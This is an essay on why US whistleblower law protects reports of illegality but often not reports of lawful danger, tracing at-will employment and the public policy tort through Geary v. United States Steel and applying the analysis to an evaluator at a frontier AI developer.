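# Why whistleblower law protects reports of illegality but often not reports of danger, and whether the reasons hold for frontier AI

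## What the legality requirement is and the reasons given for it

A whistleblower is a person inside an organization who reports wrongdoing or danger there to someone able to act on it. American law protects many whistleblowers from punishment by their employers, but the protection usually depends on what they report. An employee of a private company who is fired for reporting that the company is breaking the law can often sue, but one who is fired for reporting that it is doing something dangerous that no law forbids usually cannot.

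The legality requirement limits whistleblower protection to disclosures of actual or reasonably suspected violations of law. A minority of statutes add a danger standard, which protects disclosures of a serious danger to health or safety even if no one has broken a law.

Whether the law protects reports of danger or only reports of illegality matters most in fields where legislatures have written few rules, such as frontier AI. Lawmakers have not yet decided how much risk to accept from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An employee of such a company may therefore find a serious danger but have no violation to report.

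### At-will employment and its limits

At-will employment is the default American rule that either side may end the job at any time, for any reason the law does not forbid. *Filling in the Gap* (Ali 2026), a note in the Georgetown Law Journal, counts forty-nine states that follow it. The exception is Montana, which passed a wrongful-discharge statute in 1987. Under the at-will rule, a dismissed whistleblower has to find a law that forbids the employer's reason for firing her, because unfairness alone does not make a dismissal illegal.

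Whistleblower laws forbid retaliation, which covers more than dismissal. New York Labor Law's section on *Retaliatory action by employers* includes suspension, demotion, threats, damage to a former employee's future job prospects, and threats to contact immigration authorities. A report that triggers the prohibition is called a protected disclosure. A plaintiff normally has to show that she made a protected disclosure and that it led to the employer's action. The employer may respond that it had other grounds.

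The legality requirement is part of the definition of a protected disclosure. A court can therefore dismiss a case because the disclosure doesn't meet the requirement, without examining why the employer acted. If no other law helps the employee, an employer could admit that it fired her for her warning and still win.

Statutes and courts both protect whistleblowers. No general federal statute covers those in the private sector, but a number of federal laws cover particular industries and subjects, such as railroads, food and workplace safety. LawAI notes in *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* that some of these laws protect reports of dangerous conditions even when nobody has broken a rule. State statutes fill some of the gaps, but many apply only to public employees.

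Courts created the public policy tort, an exception to at-will employment that lets an employee sue for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy. The plaintiff must identify a clear mandate of public policy that her dismissal violates. The mandate must be a definite public rule or principle, usually found in a statute or constitution. According to Ali, most courts also ask whether her case fits one of four categories: refusing to commit an unlawful act, performing an important public obligation, exercising a statutory right, or whistleblowing. Courts in Washington, Ohio and West Virginia use a looser test. They ask whether a clear policy exists, whether discouraging the employee's conduct would jeopardize that policy, whether the conduct caused the dismissal, and whether the employer had an overriding justification.

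States differ widely on this claim. Texas allows it only for employees fired for refusing to commit an unlawful act, and Georgia does not recognize it. Some courts accept only legislation as a source of public policy, while others also consult regulations, earlier judgments and codes of professional ethics. In the stricter states the tort has a legality requirement in practice, because an employee who warned of a lawful danger cannot cite a statute to support her claim. LawAI adds that even with a lawyer's help, a whistleblower often cannot predict whether the common law will protect her.

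### A violation of law, or a danger to the public

California's general whistleblower statute contains a typical legality requirement, and it matters directly for AI because most of the companies that develop frontier models have their headquarters in the state. Section 1102.5(b) of the California Labor Code (2024) forbids retaliation where the employee has "reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation" of any state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule or regulation. These laws range widely, from wage rules to criminal statutes, but the report has to concern a suspected violation of one of them.

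New York's statute protects reports of suspected violations too, and it also covers reports of conduct that, in the employee's reasonable belief, creates a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Title 5 of the U.S. Code protects most federal civil servants who report a danger described in nearly the same words, as well as those who report gross mismanagement, gross waste of funds or abuse of authority.

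The two approaches treat lawful decisions differently. In *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc* (2023), the Supreme Court of California explained that section 1102.5(b) excludes disclosures that involve only disagreements over discretionary decisions or policy choices. The federal statute has a similar exclusion for communications about policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretion, but it does not apply when the employee reasonably believes that her disclosure is evidence of a substantial and specific danger. A federal employee can therefore be protected for criticizing a lawful policy that she reasonably believes poses such a danger, while section 1102.5(b) does not protect a California employee who does the same.

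Few states have followed New York. Ali names only two others, Maine and Colorado, and doubts whether Colorado's law, which concerns workplace dangers, is a general whistleblower statute. LawAI also points to Illinois.

### Illegality, mistake and the choice of recipient

It is easy to confuse three questions: whether the reported conduct must be illegal, whether the employee is still protected if she is wrong about its illegality, and whom she may tell. California's statute is generous on the second and third, yet it does not protect reports of conduct that is dangerous but lawful.

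Many statutes protect reports based on a reasonable belief, meaning that the employee had good grounds for her report even if it proves mistaken. A recent California case shows how far this protection can extend. In 2020 Manuel Contreras complained to supervisors at Green Thumb Produce that coworkers doing similar work earned more than he did. He believed this violated the state's Equal Pay Act, but he had misread the law. The Act forbids pay differences based on sex, race or ethnicity, and Contreras did not think any of those explained his pay. The company dismissed him and a jury found in his favor, but the trial judge threw out the whistleblower part of the verdict because of his error.

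The Court of Appeal restored it in December 2025. Contreras was wrong about the law, but a deputy labor commissioner had told him there might be a violation, and the state's own guidance on the Act was easy for a layman to misread, according to Plaintiff Magazine's *Prohibited retaliation against whistleblowers* (2026). The National Law Review adds that he had a tenth-grade education. The court stressed, though, that he had based his suspicion on an actual statute. The reasonable-belief test therefore protects an employee who is mistaken about what a law means or whether someone has broken it, but not one who knows that no law applies, even if the danger they report is real.

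Other statutes have been stricter. *Old Labor Law Section 740*, by Bond, Schoeneck & King, reproduces New York's old text, which covered only a practice that "is in violation" of law, and the violation also had to endanger the public. An employee who reasonably but mistakenly believed a practice was illegal was not protected.

The rules on who may receive a report are separate from the legality requirement. When California enacted section 1102.5 in 1984, subdivision (b) covered only disclosures to government or law enforcement agencies. In 2013 the legislature added supervisors and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the violation. In 2023 the Supreme Court of California held that a disclosure can be protected even if the recipient already knows of the problem. In that case, a bartender had complained to the nightclub's owner that he owed her wages. Despite these changes,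 the employee must still suspect a violation. New York has a broader danger standard but is stricter about recipients in one respect. An employee who goes to a public body must generally first try in good faith to notify a supervisor and give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct the problem. The statute waives this step in several situations, including an imminent and serious danger to the public.

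### The requirement at work: Coward v. MCG Health

Catherine Coward had worked as a nurse at MCG Health in Georgia since 2001. On September 15, 2009, a patient attempted suicide during her shift in the adult psychiatric unit. When her supervisor came in that night to take statements, Coward blamed short-staffing, which she called a chronic problem affecting patient care. A week later the hospital dismissed her, saying she had refused her duties as charge nurse, the nurse who runs a section of the hospital, four days before the suicide attempt. Coward had asked another nurse to take the role that day and had not told a manager.

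A second nurse, Mary Bargeron, called her manager twice on May 31, 2010 to report that the same unit was understaffed, and then refused her assignment as charge nurse. The hospital dismissed her a few days later. Both women sued under Georgia's whistleblower statute, which covers only public employers. It protects employees who disclose a violation of a law, rule or regulation, and employees who object to or refuse to take part in a practice they reasonably believe is such a violation.

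Both nurses lost without a trial. In *Coward et al. v. MCG Health, Inc* (2017), the Court of Appeals of Georgia found that before their dismissals the nurses had relied only on patients' needs and the hospital's internal staffing standards, and a hospital's own policy is not a law, rule or regulation. Coward admitted that she had never told her supervisor of any legal violation. She first alleged one in court, in response to the hospital's motion for summary judgment. The judges said that the statute requires no "magic words", called the nurses' concerns "apparently serious" and accepted that raising safety concerns is important. But they concluded that the nurses' conduct, "no matter how well-intended", was not the kind the legislature had chosen to protect.

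The court ruled only that the nurses had not reported or objected to the understaffing as a violation of law. It did not rule on whether the understaffing was illegal, though Ali treats the case as one in which it was not. The court also did not decide whether the hospital's stated reasons were the true ones, or whether MCG Health was a public employer. One of the three judges agreed only with the result, so the opinion is not binding precedent. The case still clearly illustrates the legality requirement, because the seriousness of the danger made no difference to the outcome.

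The outcome might have been different in California, even though the danger to the patient would have been the same. California regulations set nurse-to-patient ratios, so a nurse there who reported the same shortage might well be reporting a violation. California also has a separate statute that protects health workers who complain about patient safety, even if they don't allege anything illegal.

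### An evaluator at a frontier developer

Suppose an evaluator tests models before release at a frontier developer. She believes the company is about to release a model with too little testing of its ability to assist cyberattacks. No law requires more tests. She tells her manager, who does nothing, and then tells a public authority. The company dismisses her.

Both recipients she chose are acceptable under section 1102.5(b), because one is a manager with authority over her and the other is a government agency. But even if her judgment about the danger is excellent, she has no claim under that section, because she does not believe that the company is violating any law. If she had misread a regulation as requiring the tests, on grounds as good as those of Contreras, she might have won. If her complaint were that the company had skipped tests required by its internal policy, her position would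 be roughly the same as Coward's.

LawAI gives a similar example, in which a company's tests show that a model can help someone make biological weapons and the company releases it anyway. Section 1102.5 also wouldn't protect an employee who reported this, unless the release was unlawful. California's SB 53 of 2025 now protects some reports of danger from frontier models, but the danger must result from "a catastrophic risk", according to CalMatters's digest.

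A danger standard would let the evaluator bring a claim, but she might not win. In LawAI's example, the tests have already found the danger, whereas she is complaining that the testing was inadequate. A court applying New York's wording would have to decide whether she could reasonably believe that a capability the company had not properly measured posed a "substantial and specific" danger.

### The reasons given for the requirement

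Judges and legislators have defended the legality requirement on several grounds. Some of their arguments already appeared in *Geary v. United States Steel*, a 1974 Pennsylvania case in which a salesman lost his job after warning that a product was dangerous.

The democratic-deference rationale is that elected legislatures, not employees, judges or juries, should decide which business conduct is wrong. Ali reports that courts read public policy narrowly partly because they fear legislating from the bench. If a court awarded the evaluator damages, it would in effect set a testing standard that no legislature had adopted.

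The employer-autonomy rationale is that managers need freedom to choose their staff and settle lawful business disputes without answering to a court. Such disputes include disagreements about how much testing is enough and when a model is ready for release. On this view, a company that has heard an employee's objection and rejected it should be free to dismiss her if she will not accept the decision.

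The administrability rationale is that claims tied to a legal rule are predictable, provable and quick to sort. A judge can compare the evaluator's report with a statute, and an employer can check the same statute before dismissing her. Without a rule, the parties would have to litigate how dangerous the model was and how much testing a reasonable company would have done.

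## From dismissal at will to the first public policy exception, 1884 to 1973

### How judges made dismissal at will the default

The ideas behind all three rationales appear in nineteenth-century judgments about the at-will rule, long before dismissed whistleblowers began to win in court. One of the best-known judgments came from a dispute between a railroad and a shopkeeper.

L. Payne ran a store near the Western and Atlantic Railroad's depot in Chattanooga, Tennessee, and many of the railroad's workers shopped there. On February 16, 1883, the railroad's general agent gave notice that any employee on the Chattanooga payroll who traded with Payne from that day would be dismissed. Payne sued, alleging that the railroad had maliciously ruined his business. No worker was a party to the case, but the Supreme Court of Tennessee reasoned that the railroad could threaten to do anything it could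 lawfully do. The court therefore had to decide whether the railroad could lawfully dismiss workers for shopping at Payne's store.

In *Payne v. Western & Atlantic Railroad* (1884), Special Judge Ingersoll held for the majority that employers could dismiss their staff "for good cause, for no cause or even for cause morally wrong" without committing a legal wrong. A worker hired for a fixed term could sue for breach of contract if dismissed early, but a worker whose job either side could end at any time could not, because the employer had broken no promise.

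Ingersoll's supporting arguments resemble the modern ones. He asked why a man who may dismiss a servant for visiting a place he dislikes may not dismiss four workers, or a thousand, and he saw no standard a court could use to set the lawful number. He also thought that employers and workers should be equally free to part, and that judges who interfered would be exercising a "judicial tyranny". He added that Tennessee's legislature had not made such notices unlawful, though some other states had.

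However, no Tennessee statute gave employers this power either. Payne's side accepted that no statute covered the subject, and Ingersoll wrote that the case "turns upon the common law". The judges therefore supplied the rule themselves and treated the lack of a statute as support for it.

Two judges dissented. Justice Freeman argued that the common law had always grown to meet new conditions and that large employers were a new condition. He warned that the majority's rule would let them make their workers "vote as they may require", or do anything else short of a crime. Under his own rule, an employer could still dismiss workers without giving a reason, but it would owe damages to a merchant like Payne if it did so solely to injure him. The Tennessee court later moved toward Freeman's position in *Hutton v. Watters* (1915), which overruled *Payne* on deliberate injury to another's trade.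 The court quoted an English judge's view that a person who acts only to cause harm, with no lawful gain of his own in mind, has no justification. *Payne*'s passage on dismissal survived, and the Tennessee Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *Are there any legal restrictions against firing, suspending or disciplining employees?* still says that an employer may generally fire for any reason, "good or bad", or for none, before listing the exceptions.

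Pennsylvania's highest court adopted the same rule in an employee's suit, *Henry v. Pittsburgh & Lake Erie Railroad* (1891). In 1887 the railroad had suspended everyone in its ticket department over alleged irregularities, including Henry, a traveling passenger agent. He said the investigation had cleared him, but the railroad did not take him back. Chief Justice Paxson wrote that an employer could dismiss "with or without cause, at pleasure", unless a contract prevented it, so the railroad's alleged malice was irrelevant. He cited no statute or earlier decision, but thought that questioning the employer's right would be too great a shock to relations between employers and employees. Pomeroy still quoted the passage as Pennsylvania law in *Geary v. United States Steel Corp* (1974).

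### Constitutional protection and its withdrawal

Early in the twentieth century, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the at-will rule constitutional protection. Congress had made it a crime in 1898 for an interstate railroad to dismiss a worker for belonging to a union. In *Adair v. United States* (1908), the Court struck down that provision as a violation of the freedom of contract it found in the Fifth Amendment. In *Coppage v. Kansas* (1915), it relied on the Fourteenth Amendment to strike down a state law that barred employers from requiring workers to promise not to belong to a union. For much of the next three decades, judges both supplied the default rule and limited the power of legislatures to change it.

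The Court changed course in 1937, when it upheld the National Labor Relations Act, which forbids dismissal for union activity. In 1941 it said that its later decisions had deprived *Adair* and *Coppage* of their authority. Legislatures could now restrict dismissal, and they began to do so. Ali points to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employment decisions based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin, and to later statutes on age and disability.

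This history complicates the democratic-deference rationale. A court that declines to create an exception because legislatures should make the law leaves in place a rule that earlier judges made. But legislatures have been able to replace that rule since 1937, and except in Montana they have only made exceptions to it. Some have written the rule into statute. By 1959 California's at-will rule was in section 2922 of its Labor Code, so a California judge who limited dismissal was qualifying a statute as well as a judicial doctrine.

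### How contract law defined public policy

Judges who wanted to limit the at-will rule borrowed the term "public policy" from contract law. In a history of the idea in English common law, Farshad Ghodoosi traces the term to the eighteenth century. Courts came to treat public policy as separate from illegality. A contract that offended public policy was not void, but no court would enforce it, so the doctrine originally let a judge refuse to help a party who had broken no law.

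That discretion worried judges. Williston's *Variation Of Public Policy*, a section of a treatise on contracts, reproduces an English judgment that repeats two warnings. One compared public policy to "a very unruly horse" that might carry its rider anywhere. In the other, Lord Halsbury denied that any court could invent a new head of public policy, though the judge who quoted him doubted that this was consistent with the case law. One American response was to limit the sources judges could use to identify public policy. In *Cahill v. Gilman*, a New York contract case, Benedict (1914) said that a state had no public policy outside its constitution and laws, although he counted judicial records as a source of it.

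Two decisions of the 1940s gave fuller tests, though neither involved a dismissal. In the first, a creditor tried to seize a payment that a Philadelphia police benefit association owed to a woman whose father, a member, had died. Pennsylvania statutes protected such payments from creditors if they came from a "fraternal" society, meaning one with lodges, which this association lacked. A lower court protected the money anyway, on grounds of public policy.

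The state's Supreme Court reversed. Justice Stern, in *Mamlin v. Genoe* (1941), wrote that a court may speak for the community only when a policy so plainly helps or harms people's health, safety, morals or welfare that there is "a virtual unanimity of opinion" about it. His examples included unreasonable restraints on marriage or trade, collusive divorces and interference with freedom of religion. He left controversial economic and social questions to the legislature, partly because a court had no means to study the facts and conditions involved.

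Stern's test allows a court to act on an unwritten policy if nearly everyone shares it. But the test excludes almost any subject on which informed people disagree, such as how much testing a new product needs. Stern also had evidence that the legislature's permission was deliberate. It had passed separate sets of statutes for the two kinds of society and exempted only one of them, which he took to reflect a valid reason and "not mere oversight". His argument is weaker where the legislature has never considered the question, though his point about the limits of a court's knowledge still applies.

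The second decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Muschany v. United States* (1945), concerned land for a munitions plant in Missouri. In 1940 the War Department used an agent to obtain options from landowners and let him earn five percent of the sale price, so he gained when the government paid more. The government later refused to honor some of the contracts, arguing, among other things, that they violated public policy. The majority enforced the contracts, holding that judges should find public policy in laws and legal precedents, not in "general considerations of supposed public interests". It said that paying an agent this way might be unwise, but that courts had to wait for Congress to decide whether to forbid it.

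Even this stricter test left some room for unwritten policy, since the Court said that it might also act on long governmental practice or on violations of "obvious ethical or moral standards". The Court was also reluctant to invalidate the contracts in this case because the landowners had made them in good faith and the government was trying to escape them. An employee who sues over a dismissal at will asks a court to limit a power that the employer holds by default, rather than to cancel an agreed price. The argument for waiting for the legislature may still be sound in her case, but it must rest on something other than the security of contracts.

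### Petermann: dismissal for refusing to lie

In 1955, a committee of the California Assembly subpoenaed Peter Petermann, who had worked for almost ten years as a business agent for a Teamsters union local in the state. He alleged that the local's secretary-treasurer told him to testify falsely, that he answered truthfully, and that the secretary-treasurer dismissed him the next day. The trial judge ruled for the union without hearing evidence, because an employer could dismiss an employee at will.

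Lawyers usually trace the public policy tort to the decision that reversed this ruling, the California Court of Appeal's *Petermann v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters* (1959). The court accepted the at-will rule but said that either a statute or public policy could limit it. It quoted a very broad definition of public policy from contract cases, under which no one may lawfully do what has "a tendency to be injurious to the public". Taken alone, that wording could cover many dangers that are otherwise lawful.

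The court relied on a narrower ground, California's Penal Code, which made it a crime to commit perjury or to ask someone else to commit it. Neither provision mentioned dismissal or let an employee sue. But an employer who could fire a worker for telling the truth would have a powerful means of producing false testimony, and the threat of prosecution might not always be enough to prevent it. The court concluded that the state's declared policy against perjury could have full effect only if civil law denied employers that power. The judges therefore created a remedy against conduct that the legislature had already decided was wrong.

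Petermann later won $50,000 for lost earnings, and the union appealed. It argued that he did not deserve a remedy because he had invested in businesses he policed for the union. Justice Kingsley, in *Petermann v. International Brotherhood of Teamsters* (1963), replied that no statute or decision made the investments illegal, and that the legislature should set any limits on what union officers could do, whatever the judges thought of the investments as social policy. Deference to the legislature helped the employee here because the employer was asking a court to condemn lawful conduct.

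### Frampton: dismissal for using a statutory right

Few courts followed *Petermann* at first. The next important step was an Indiana case about workers' compensation, the system under which employers pay for injuries at work. According to Quimbee's summary of *Frampton v. Central Indiana Gas Co*, Dorothy Frampton injured her arm on the job and could not work for four months. Her employer paid her medical bills and full salary but did not tell her that she might be entitled to more. About nineteen months after the injury, she claimed compensation for losing 30 percent of the use of her arm. She received a settlement, and a month later the company dismissed her.

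Two Indiana courts rejected her suit, holding that the law gave her no claim, but the state's Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Hunter (1973), in *Frampton v. Central Ind. Gas Co*, began with the compensation statute, which gave injured employees a right to payment and employers a duty to provide it. It also barred employers from using any contract, rule, regulation "or other device" to escape their obligations. Hunter counted a threat of dismissal as such a device, because a worker who feared for her job might not claim. The statute therefore provided both the public policy and wording that judges could apply to the threat.

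The exception that Hunter recognized spread widely but stayed narrow. Open Casebook's *Retaliation for filing workers' compensation claims* reports that virtually every state now lets injured workers sue if their employers dismiss them for filing a claim. In 2025 the Indiana Supreme Court still described *Frampton* as a "limited exception" for employees dismissed "solely for exercising a statutorily conferred right". Someone who warns of a danger to others is usually not exercising such a right. In *Campbell v. Eli Lilly*, an employee alleged that a drug company had dismissed him for raising concerns about the safety of its drugs, and Indiana law gave him no remedy. One Indiana Supreme Court opinion called this "repugnant" because federal statutes were meant to protect the public from dangerous drugs.

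Neither Petermann nor Frampton was a whistleblower in the usual sense. Petermann refused to commit a crime, and Frampton claimed money she was legally entitled to. Both courts could point to a statute, so neither had to decide whether an employee should lose without one. The cases therefore show that a statute can be enough to establish public policy, but not that one is necessary.

### Blades's proposal for a tort of abusive discharge

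In 1967, between the two decisions, the law professor Lawrence Blades proposed a remedy that did not require a statute. His article in the Columbia Law Review, *Employment at Will vs. Individual Freedom*, started from the fact that most Americans depended on a wage. In *Geary*, Pomeroy borrowed a passage from it about how people who lose their jobs lose every resource except social security. Union contracts often protected workers from arbitrary dismissal, but most employees had no such contract.

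Blades proposed a tort of abusive discharge, which would let an employee sue if he was dismissed for resisting his employer's attempt to coerce him in a way that had no reasonable relation to the job. Because the wrong lay in the employer's motive, the proposal directly challenged *Payne*, in which Ingersoll had held that a bad motive could not make a lawful act wrongful. Blades answered that other torts, such as abuse of process, made a person liable for using a legal right for an improper end. His test would have covered Freeman's example of an employer who dictates how its workers vote. A warning about the employer's own product is a harder case, since the safety of what a company sells is plainly related to the work.

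He also saw the main practical objection, which was that jurors might identify with the employee and believe a resentful worker's plausible but invented story of coercion. Employers who feared such suits might keep people they ought to let go. The danger was greatest with senior staff, whose value depends on qualities such as judgment and initiative that are hard to prove in court. Blades answered by putting the burden of proof on the employee, who would need substantial evidence of the improper motive. The employer would not have to show good cause for the dismissal.

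*Payne* had quoted a similar fear, that lawsuits would turn into "a wrangle over motives and feelings". The trial in Petermann's case gives some idea of how such a dispute could go. The union said it had dismissed him for dishonesty and for false statements about its lawyer. Over four days the court heard conflicting testimony, with discrepancies on both sides, and evidence that the secretary-treasurer had called Petermann's work satisfactory shortly before the dismissal. The judge found that the union's stated reasons were not genuine. But he sat without a jury, so the case did not test Blades's worry about jurors.

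## Geary v. United States Steel: the salesman who warned of a dangerous product

George Geary asked the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania for an exception like those that had helped Petermann and Frampton. But he had warned his employer that one of its products was dangerous, and his case did not depend on any statute that forbade selling it.

### What Geary alleged

Geary sold tubular steel products to the oil and gas industry for U.S. Steel from 1953 until July 13, 1967, when the company dismissed him without notice. By his account, the trouble began with a new casing, a kind of pipe designed for use under high pressure. He believed that the company had not tested it adequately and that it seriously endangered anyone who used it. His superiors told him to "follow directions". He agreed but kept expressing his reservations, and eventually took them to the vice-president in charge of selling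 the casing, whom he knew well. The company re-evaluated the casing and withdrew it from the market before dismissing him.

Geary sued for lost income, mental anguish and damage to his reputation in the industry, and asked for punitive damages. He attached to his complaint a decision by the state's unemployment compensation board finding that he was not guilty of willful misconduct.

No court tested this account, and whether the casing was dangerous remains unknown. U.S. Steel filed a demurrer, an objection that a plaintiff has no legal claim even if everything he alleges is true, and the trial judge dismissed the case on that basis. Justice Pomeroy, writing for the majority of the state's Supreme Court, therefore had to accept Geary's facts. In its brief, the company denied that it had withdrawn the casing because of Geary and offered to prove that it had sold the product for several years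 without incident. Pomeroy set this aside as irrelevant at that stage.

### The majority's reasoning

Pomeroy accepted that work had changed since the nineteenth century and that large corporations now "wield an awesome power over their employees". But no Pennsylvania court had ever let an at-will employee sue over a dismissal unless a statute allowed it. The Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, also gave employers a privilege to end such a job whatever their motive, and none of its exceptions applied to Geary.

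Geary's lawyers tried to get around the privilege by arguing that, since Pennsylvania courts already let at-will employees sue third parties who interfered with their jobs, employees should be able to sue the employer too. Pomeroy answered that an outsider needs a justification, whereas an employer had a privilege "hitherto regarded as virtually absolute". This is the employer-autonomy rationale, which at this point he assumed without defending. The distinction between outsiders and employers has lasted. Fifty years later, in *Cara Salsberg v. Donna Mann and Drexel University*, Chief Justice Todd (2024) noted that the court's majority recognized claims against third parties for interfering with at-will employment.

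Geary's lawyers also argued from motive, as Blades had, and compared the dismissal to other abuses of a legal right. In one case they cited, a federal reserve bank had saved up checks drawn on independent banks to force them into the federal reserve system. Pomeroy thought the comparison reasonable, but only if the employer specifically intended to harm the employee or achieve some other forbidden goal. It could not be enough that the employer knew the dismissal would hurt someone, because nearly every dismissal does, and employers would then lose their power to dismiss. He added in a footnote that such a loose rule might also let employers sue key staff who resigned. Defenders of the at-will rule often appeal to this symmetry between employers and employees. Ali objects that they confuse symmetry with fairness, since many workers live from one paycheck to the next.

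Pomeroy found no specific intent in Geary's complaint. He wrote that the most natural inference was that Geary had "made a nuisance of himself" and that the company had dismissed him "to preserve administrative order in its own house". Pomeroy's regard for employer autonomy determined how he read the facts. If keeping order is a legitimate reason for dismissal, an employee who describes how hard he pressed his warning also gives his employer a defense.

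Finally, Geary argued that he had acted in the public interest. Pomeroy replied that Geary only sold the product, and that nothing in the complaint suggested he had expert qualifications or that his duties included judging safety. That left only his good intentions, which most dismissed employees could claim. This is partly an argument about workability, because a court that protected every sincere employee would have no way to sort the claims.

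Pomeroy also expected that allowing such suits would bring the courts more cases and "thorny problems of proof", but he agreed with Geary that these difficulties did not in themselves justify turning away someone with a valid claim. The practical burden on the courts therefore supported his decision but was not decisive.

He was more worried that the constant threat of lawsuits would discourage employers from making critical judgments about their staff, and he quoted Blades's account of that danger at length. He added that even a gifted employee who cannot work with his colleagues may be useless to a company. Geary had gone over the heads of his immediate superiors, and his good motives did not reduce the company's interest in protecting its normal procedures from disruption. The opinion depends most heavily on this employer-autonomy rationale.

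Finally, Pomeroy had to explain why Petermann and Frampton had won in other states. In their cases, he said, the mandates of public policy were "clear and compelling". He noted that California's courts had since confined *Petermann* to policies that the legislature had explicitly declared. The democratic-deference rationale appears here, but mostly in a footnote. Pomeroy cited nothing to show that Pennsylvania's legislature had ever considered warnings like Geary's. He wrote that a new claim was not the best way to encourage employees to speak up, and that on balance public policy seemed to weigh against it. This was his own judgment about what would serve the public, which judges should avoid making under the democratic-deference rationale.

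The holding was narrower than the reasoning. The court held only that an at-will employee has no claim if his own legal complaint discloses "a plausible and legitimate reason" for the dismissal and the dismissal violates no clear mandate of public policy. Pomeroy left open the possibility that an employer might be liable if it used dismissal to intrude on parts of an employee's life in which it had no legitimate interest, particularly if this threatened a recognized public policy.

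### The dissent

The court divided four to three. Justices Nix and Manderino dissented without writing opinions, and Justice Roberts wrote a long one.

Roberts thought the clear mandate already existed in product liability law. Pennsylvania's courts made manufacturers compensate people injured by their defective goods, and he reasoned that a society which does this must also want to prevent the injuries. The majority addressed the point only briefly. Geary's brief had suggested that continued sales might have exposed the company to criminal and civil liability, and Pomeroy called this speculation, particularly since the product was allegedly off the market. Roberts had the stronger argument on general policy, because Pennsylvania plainly wanted to prevent injuries from defective pipes. But product liability law mainly settles who pays after a defective product has hurt someone. It gave a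 court much less guidance on the issue that Geary and his superiors had disagreed about, which was how much testing a company owed the public before it sold a new casing.

Roberts's other source was agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Under the Restatement of Agency, an employee must make reasonable efforts to pass on information that is relevant to his work and that his employer would want. Roberts argued that the company could have dismissed Geary for keeping quiet about the casing, so it made no sense to let the company dismiss him for speaking up as well.

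Pomeroy answered that Geary had gone beyond any such duty, and that the rule was irrelevant to the case anyway. This answer has some merit, because an employee owes the duty to his employer rather than to the public, and Geary had arguably fulfilled it once his superiors had heard him and told him to follow directions. But the vice-president apparently wanted the information, since the company re-evaluated the product after receiving it.

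Roberts replied to the practical objections that courts "are daily confronted with the task of separating wheat from chaff" and that employers would keep their right to dismiss for cause. He also pointed out that the majority had quoted Blades's worries about proof but not his conclusion that these problems were "not insurmountable". Roberts thought the case itself showed the fallacy in the argument about hiring and keeping the best people. If the threat of a lawsuit kept employees like Geary on the payroll, both the company and the public would benefit.

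He rejected the democratic-deference rationale, writing that a court could act on public policy "whether the Legislature has or has not yet acted". He compared Geary to the tenant in a 1968 case, where a federal court ruled that a landlord who could evict for any legal reason, or for none, could not evict a tenant in retaliation for reporting housing code violations. The comparison shows that judges can limit a power that looks absolute, but it gives less support to employees who report lawful dangers, because the tenant could cite a housing code.

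### Whether it should matter that Geary was right

Roberts thought the withdrawal of the casing showed that Geary's assessment had been correct. Pomeroy counted it against Geary, because he saw no basis for inferring that the company had dismissed Geary out of spite when Geary had prevailed inside it. This reasoning oddly gives an employee whose warning succeeds a weaker claim than one whose employer ignores him.

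Pomeroy's inference about motive is reasonable, since a company that acts on a warning has shown that it can listen to bad news. But managers who have to withdraw a product at a salesman's urging may also resent him, and only a trial could have shown whether these managers did. Roberts noted that a demurrer admits both the plaintiff's facts and the reasonable inferences from them. Pomeroy replied that judges did not have to "put aside our common sense" when they read a complaint. Yet he was choosing between two believable accounts of why the company fired Geary before anyone had given evidence.

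His remark about good intentions is weaker. Unlike most dismissed employees who can say they meant well, Geary could also say that his employer changed its mind about the product after hearing him out. A court could have used the product's withdrawal as evidence to tell him apart from someone who was merely sincere.

Still, it would be a mistake to protect only the employees who turn out to be right. An employee has to decide whether to speak before anyone knows if the product is dangerous, and under such a rule she would lose her protection if she turned out to be wrong. The rule would also give companies a reason to keep selling a doubtful product, because withdrawing it would help the employee's lawsuit. And a withdrawal doesn't prove that a product was dangerous, since the company may just be cautious.

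A reasonable-belief test avoids these problems by considering the grounds the employee had when she spoke. Contreras won under such a test, though for a report of illegality. If Pennsylvania had applied it to reports of danger, Geary would have had to show what he knew about the testing of the casing. The product's withdrawal would have helped his case but not decided it. Ali goes further, arguing that the tort should cover all internal complaints about public health or safety, which would have given Geary a claim.

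### Employees whose job is to judge safety

The majority opinion contains a concession that matters more today than it did to Geary. Pomeroy wrote that the potential for abuse of the power to dismiss is especially serious where an employee must exercise "independent, expert judgment in matters of product safety". He left open whether such an employee would win, because Geary had not presented himself as one.

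If the concession is right, it weakens two of the three rationales as applied to employees hired to judge whether a company's products are safe. Reaching unwelcome conclusions is part of their work, so it does not disrupt that work. Their methods and test results also give a court firmer evidence than good intentions. The democratic-deference rationale is unaffected, because an expert's opinion that a product is dangerous, however sound, does not mean that a legislature has forbidden it.

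The evaluator at the frontier developer fits Pomeroy's description closely. Her job is to judge whether a model is safe to release, and she has the technical training that Geary lacked, so a court could not discount her warning for lack of expertise. But Blades's worry about senior staff applies to her too. The more a company relies on someone's judgment, the more it needs to be able to decide that her judgment is poor. She would still face both parts of the *Geary* holding. Her complaint would describe a dispute with her manager about how much testing was enough, which the company could present as a legitimate reason for firing her, and she could cite no clear mandate that required more testing.

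One case suggests that an expert role does little to help a dismissed employee under Pennsylvania law. Brennan, who worked for the drug company Cephalon, had written a report that found non-compliance. He alleged that Cephalon dismissed him for refusing to change that finding to compliance and for insisting that he would give the data to the Food and Drug Administration if the company did not. According to the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania, a district court ruled for Cephalon in 2007 without a trial because the dismissal did not fall under the state's public policy exception.

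### How Pennsylvania courts have applied the rule

Although Geary lost, Pennsylvania lawyers trace the state's public policy exception to his case. Judge Olson (2024), in *Devore, P. v. Metro Aviation, Inc*, called it the first decision in which the state's Supreme Court acknowledged one. The courts have kept the exception narrow. In *Rothrock v. Rothrock Motor Sales Inc* (2005), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld an extension of an earlier exception but still wrote that the state had been "consistently reluctant to erode" the at-will rule.

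*McLaughlin v. Gastrointestinal Specialists* (2000) showed that even a report of illegality might not be enough to protect an employee. Mary McLaughlin alleged that her employer had fired her for complaining to it about violations of federal workplace safety regulations. A majority of the court ruled against her because she had not complained to a state agency and because a federal regulation does not by itself establish Pennsylvania's public policy. The court said a plaintiff needed more than "a bald reference to a violation of a federal regulation".

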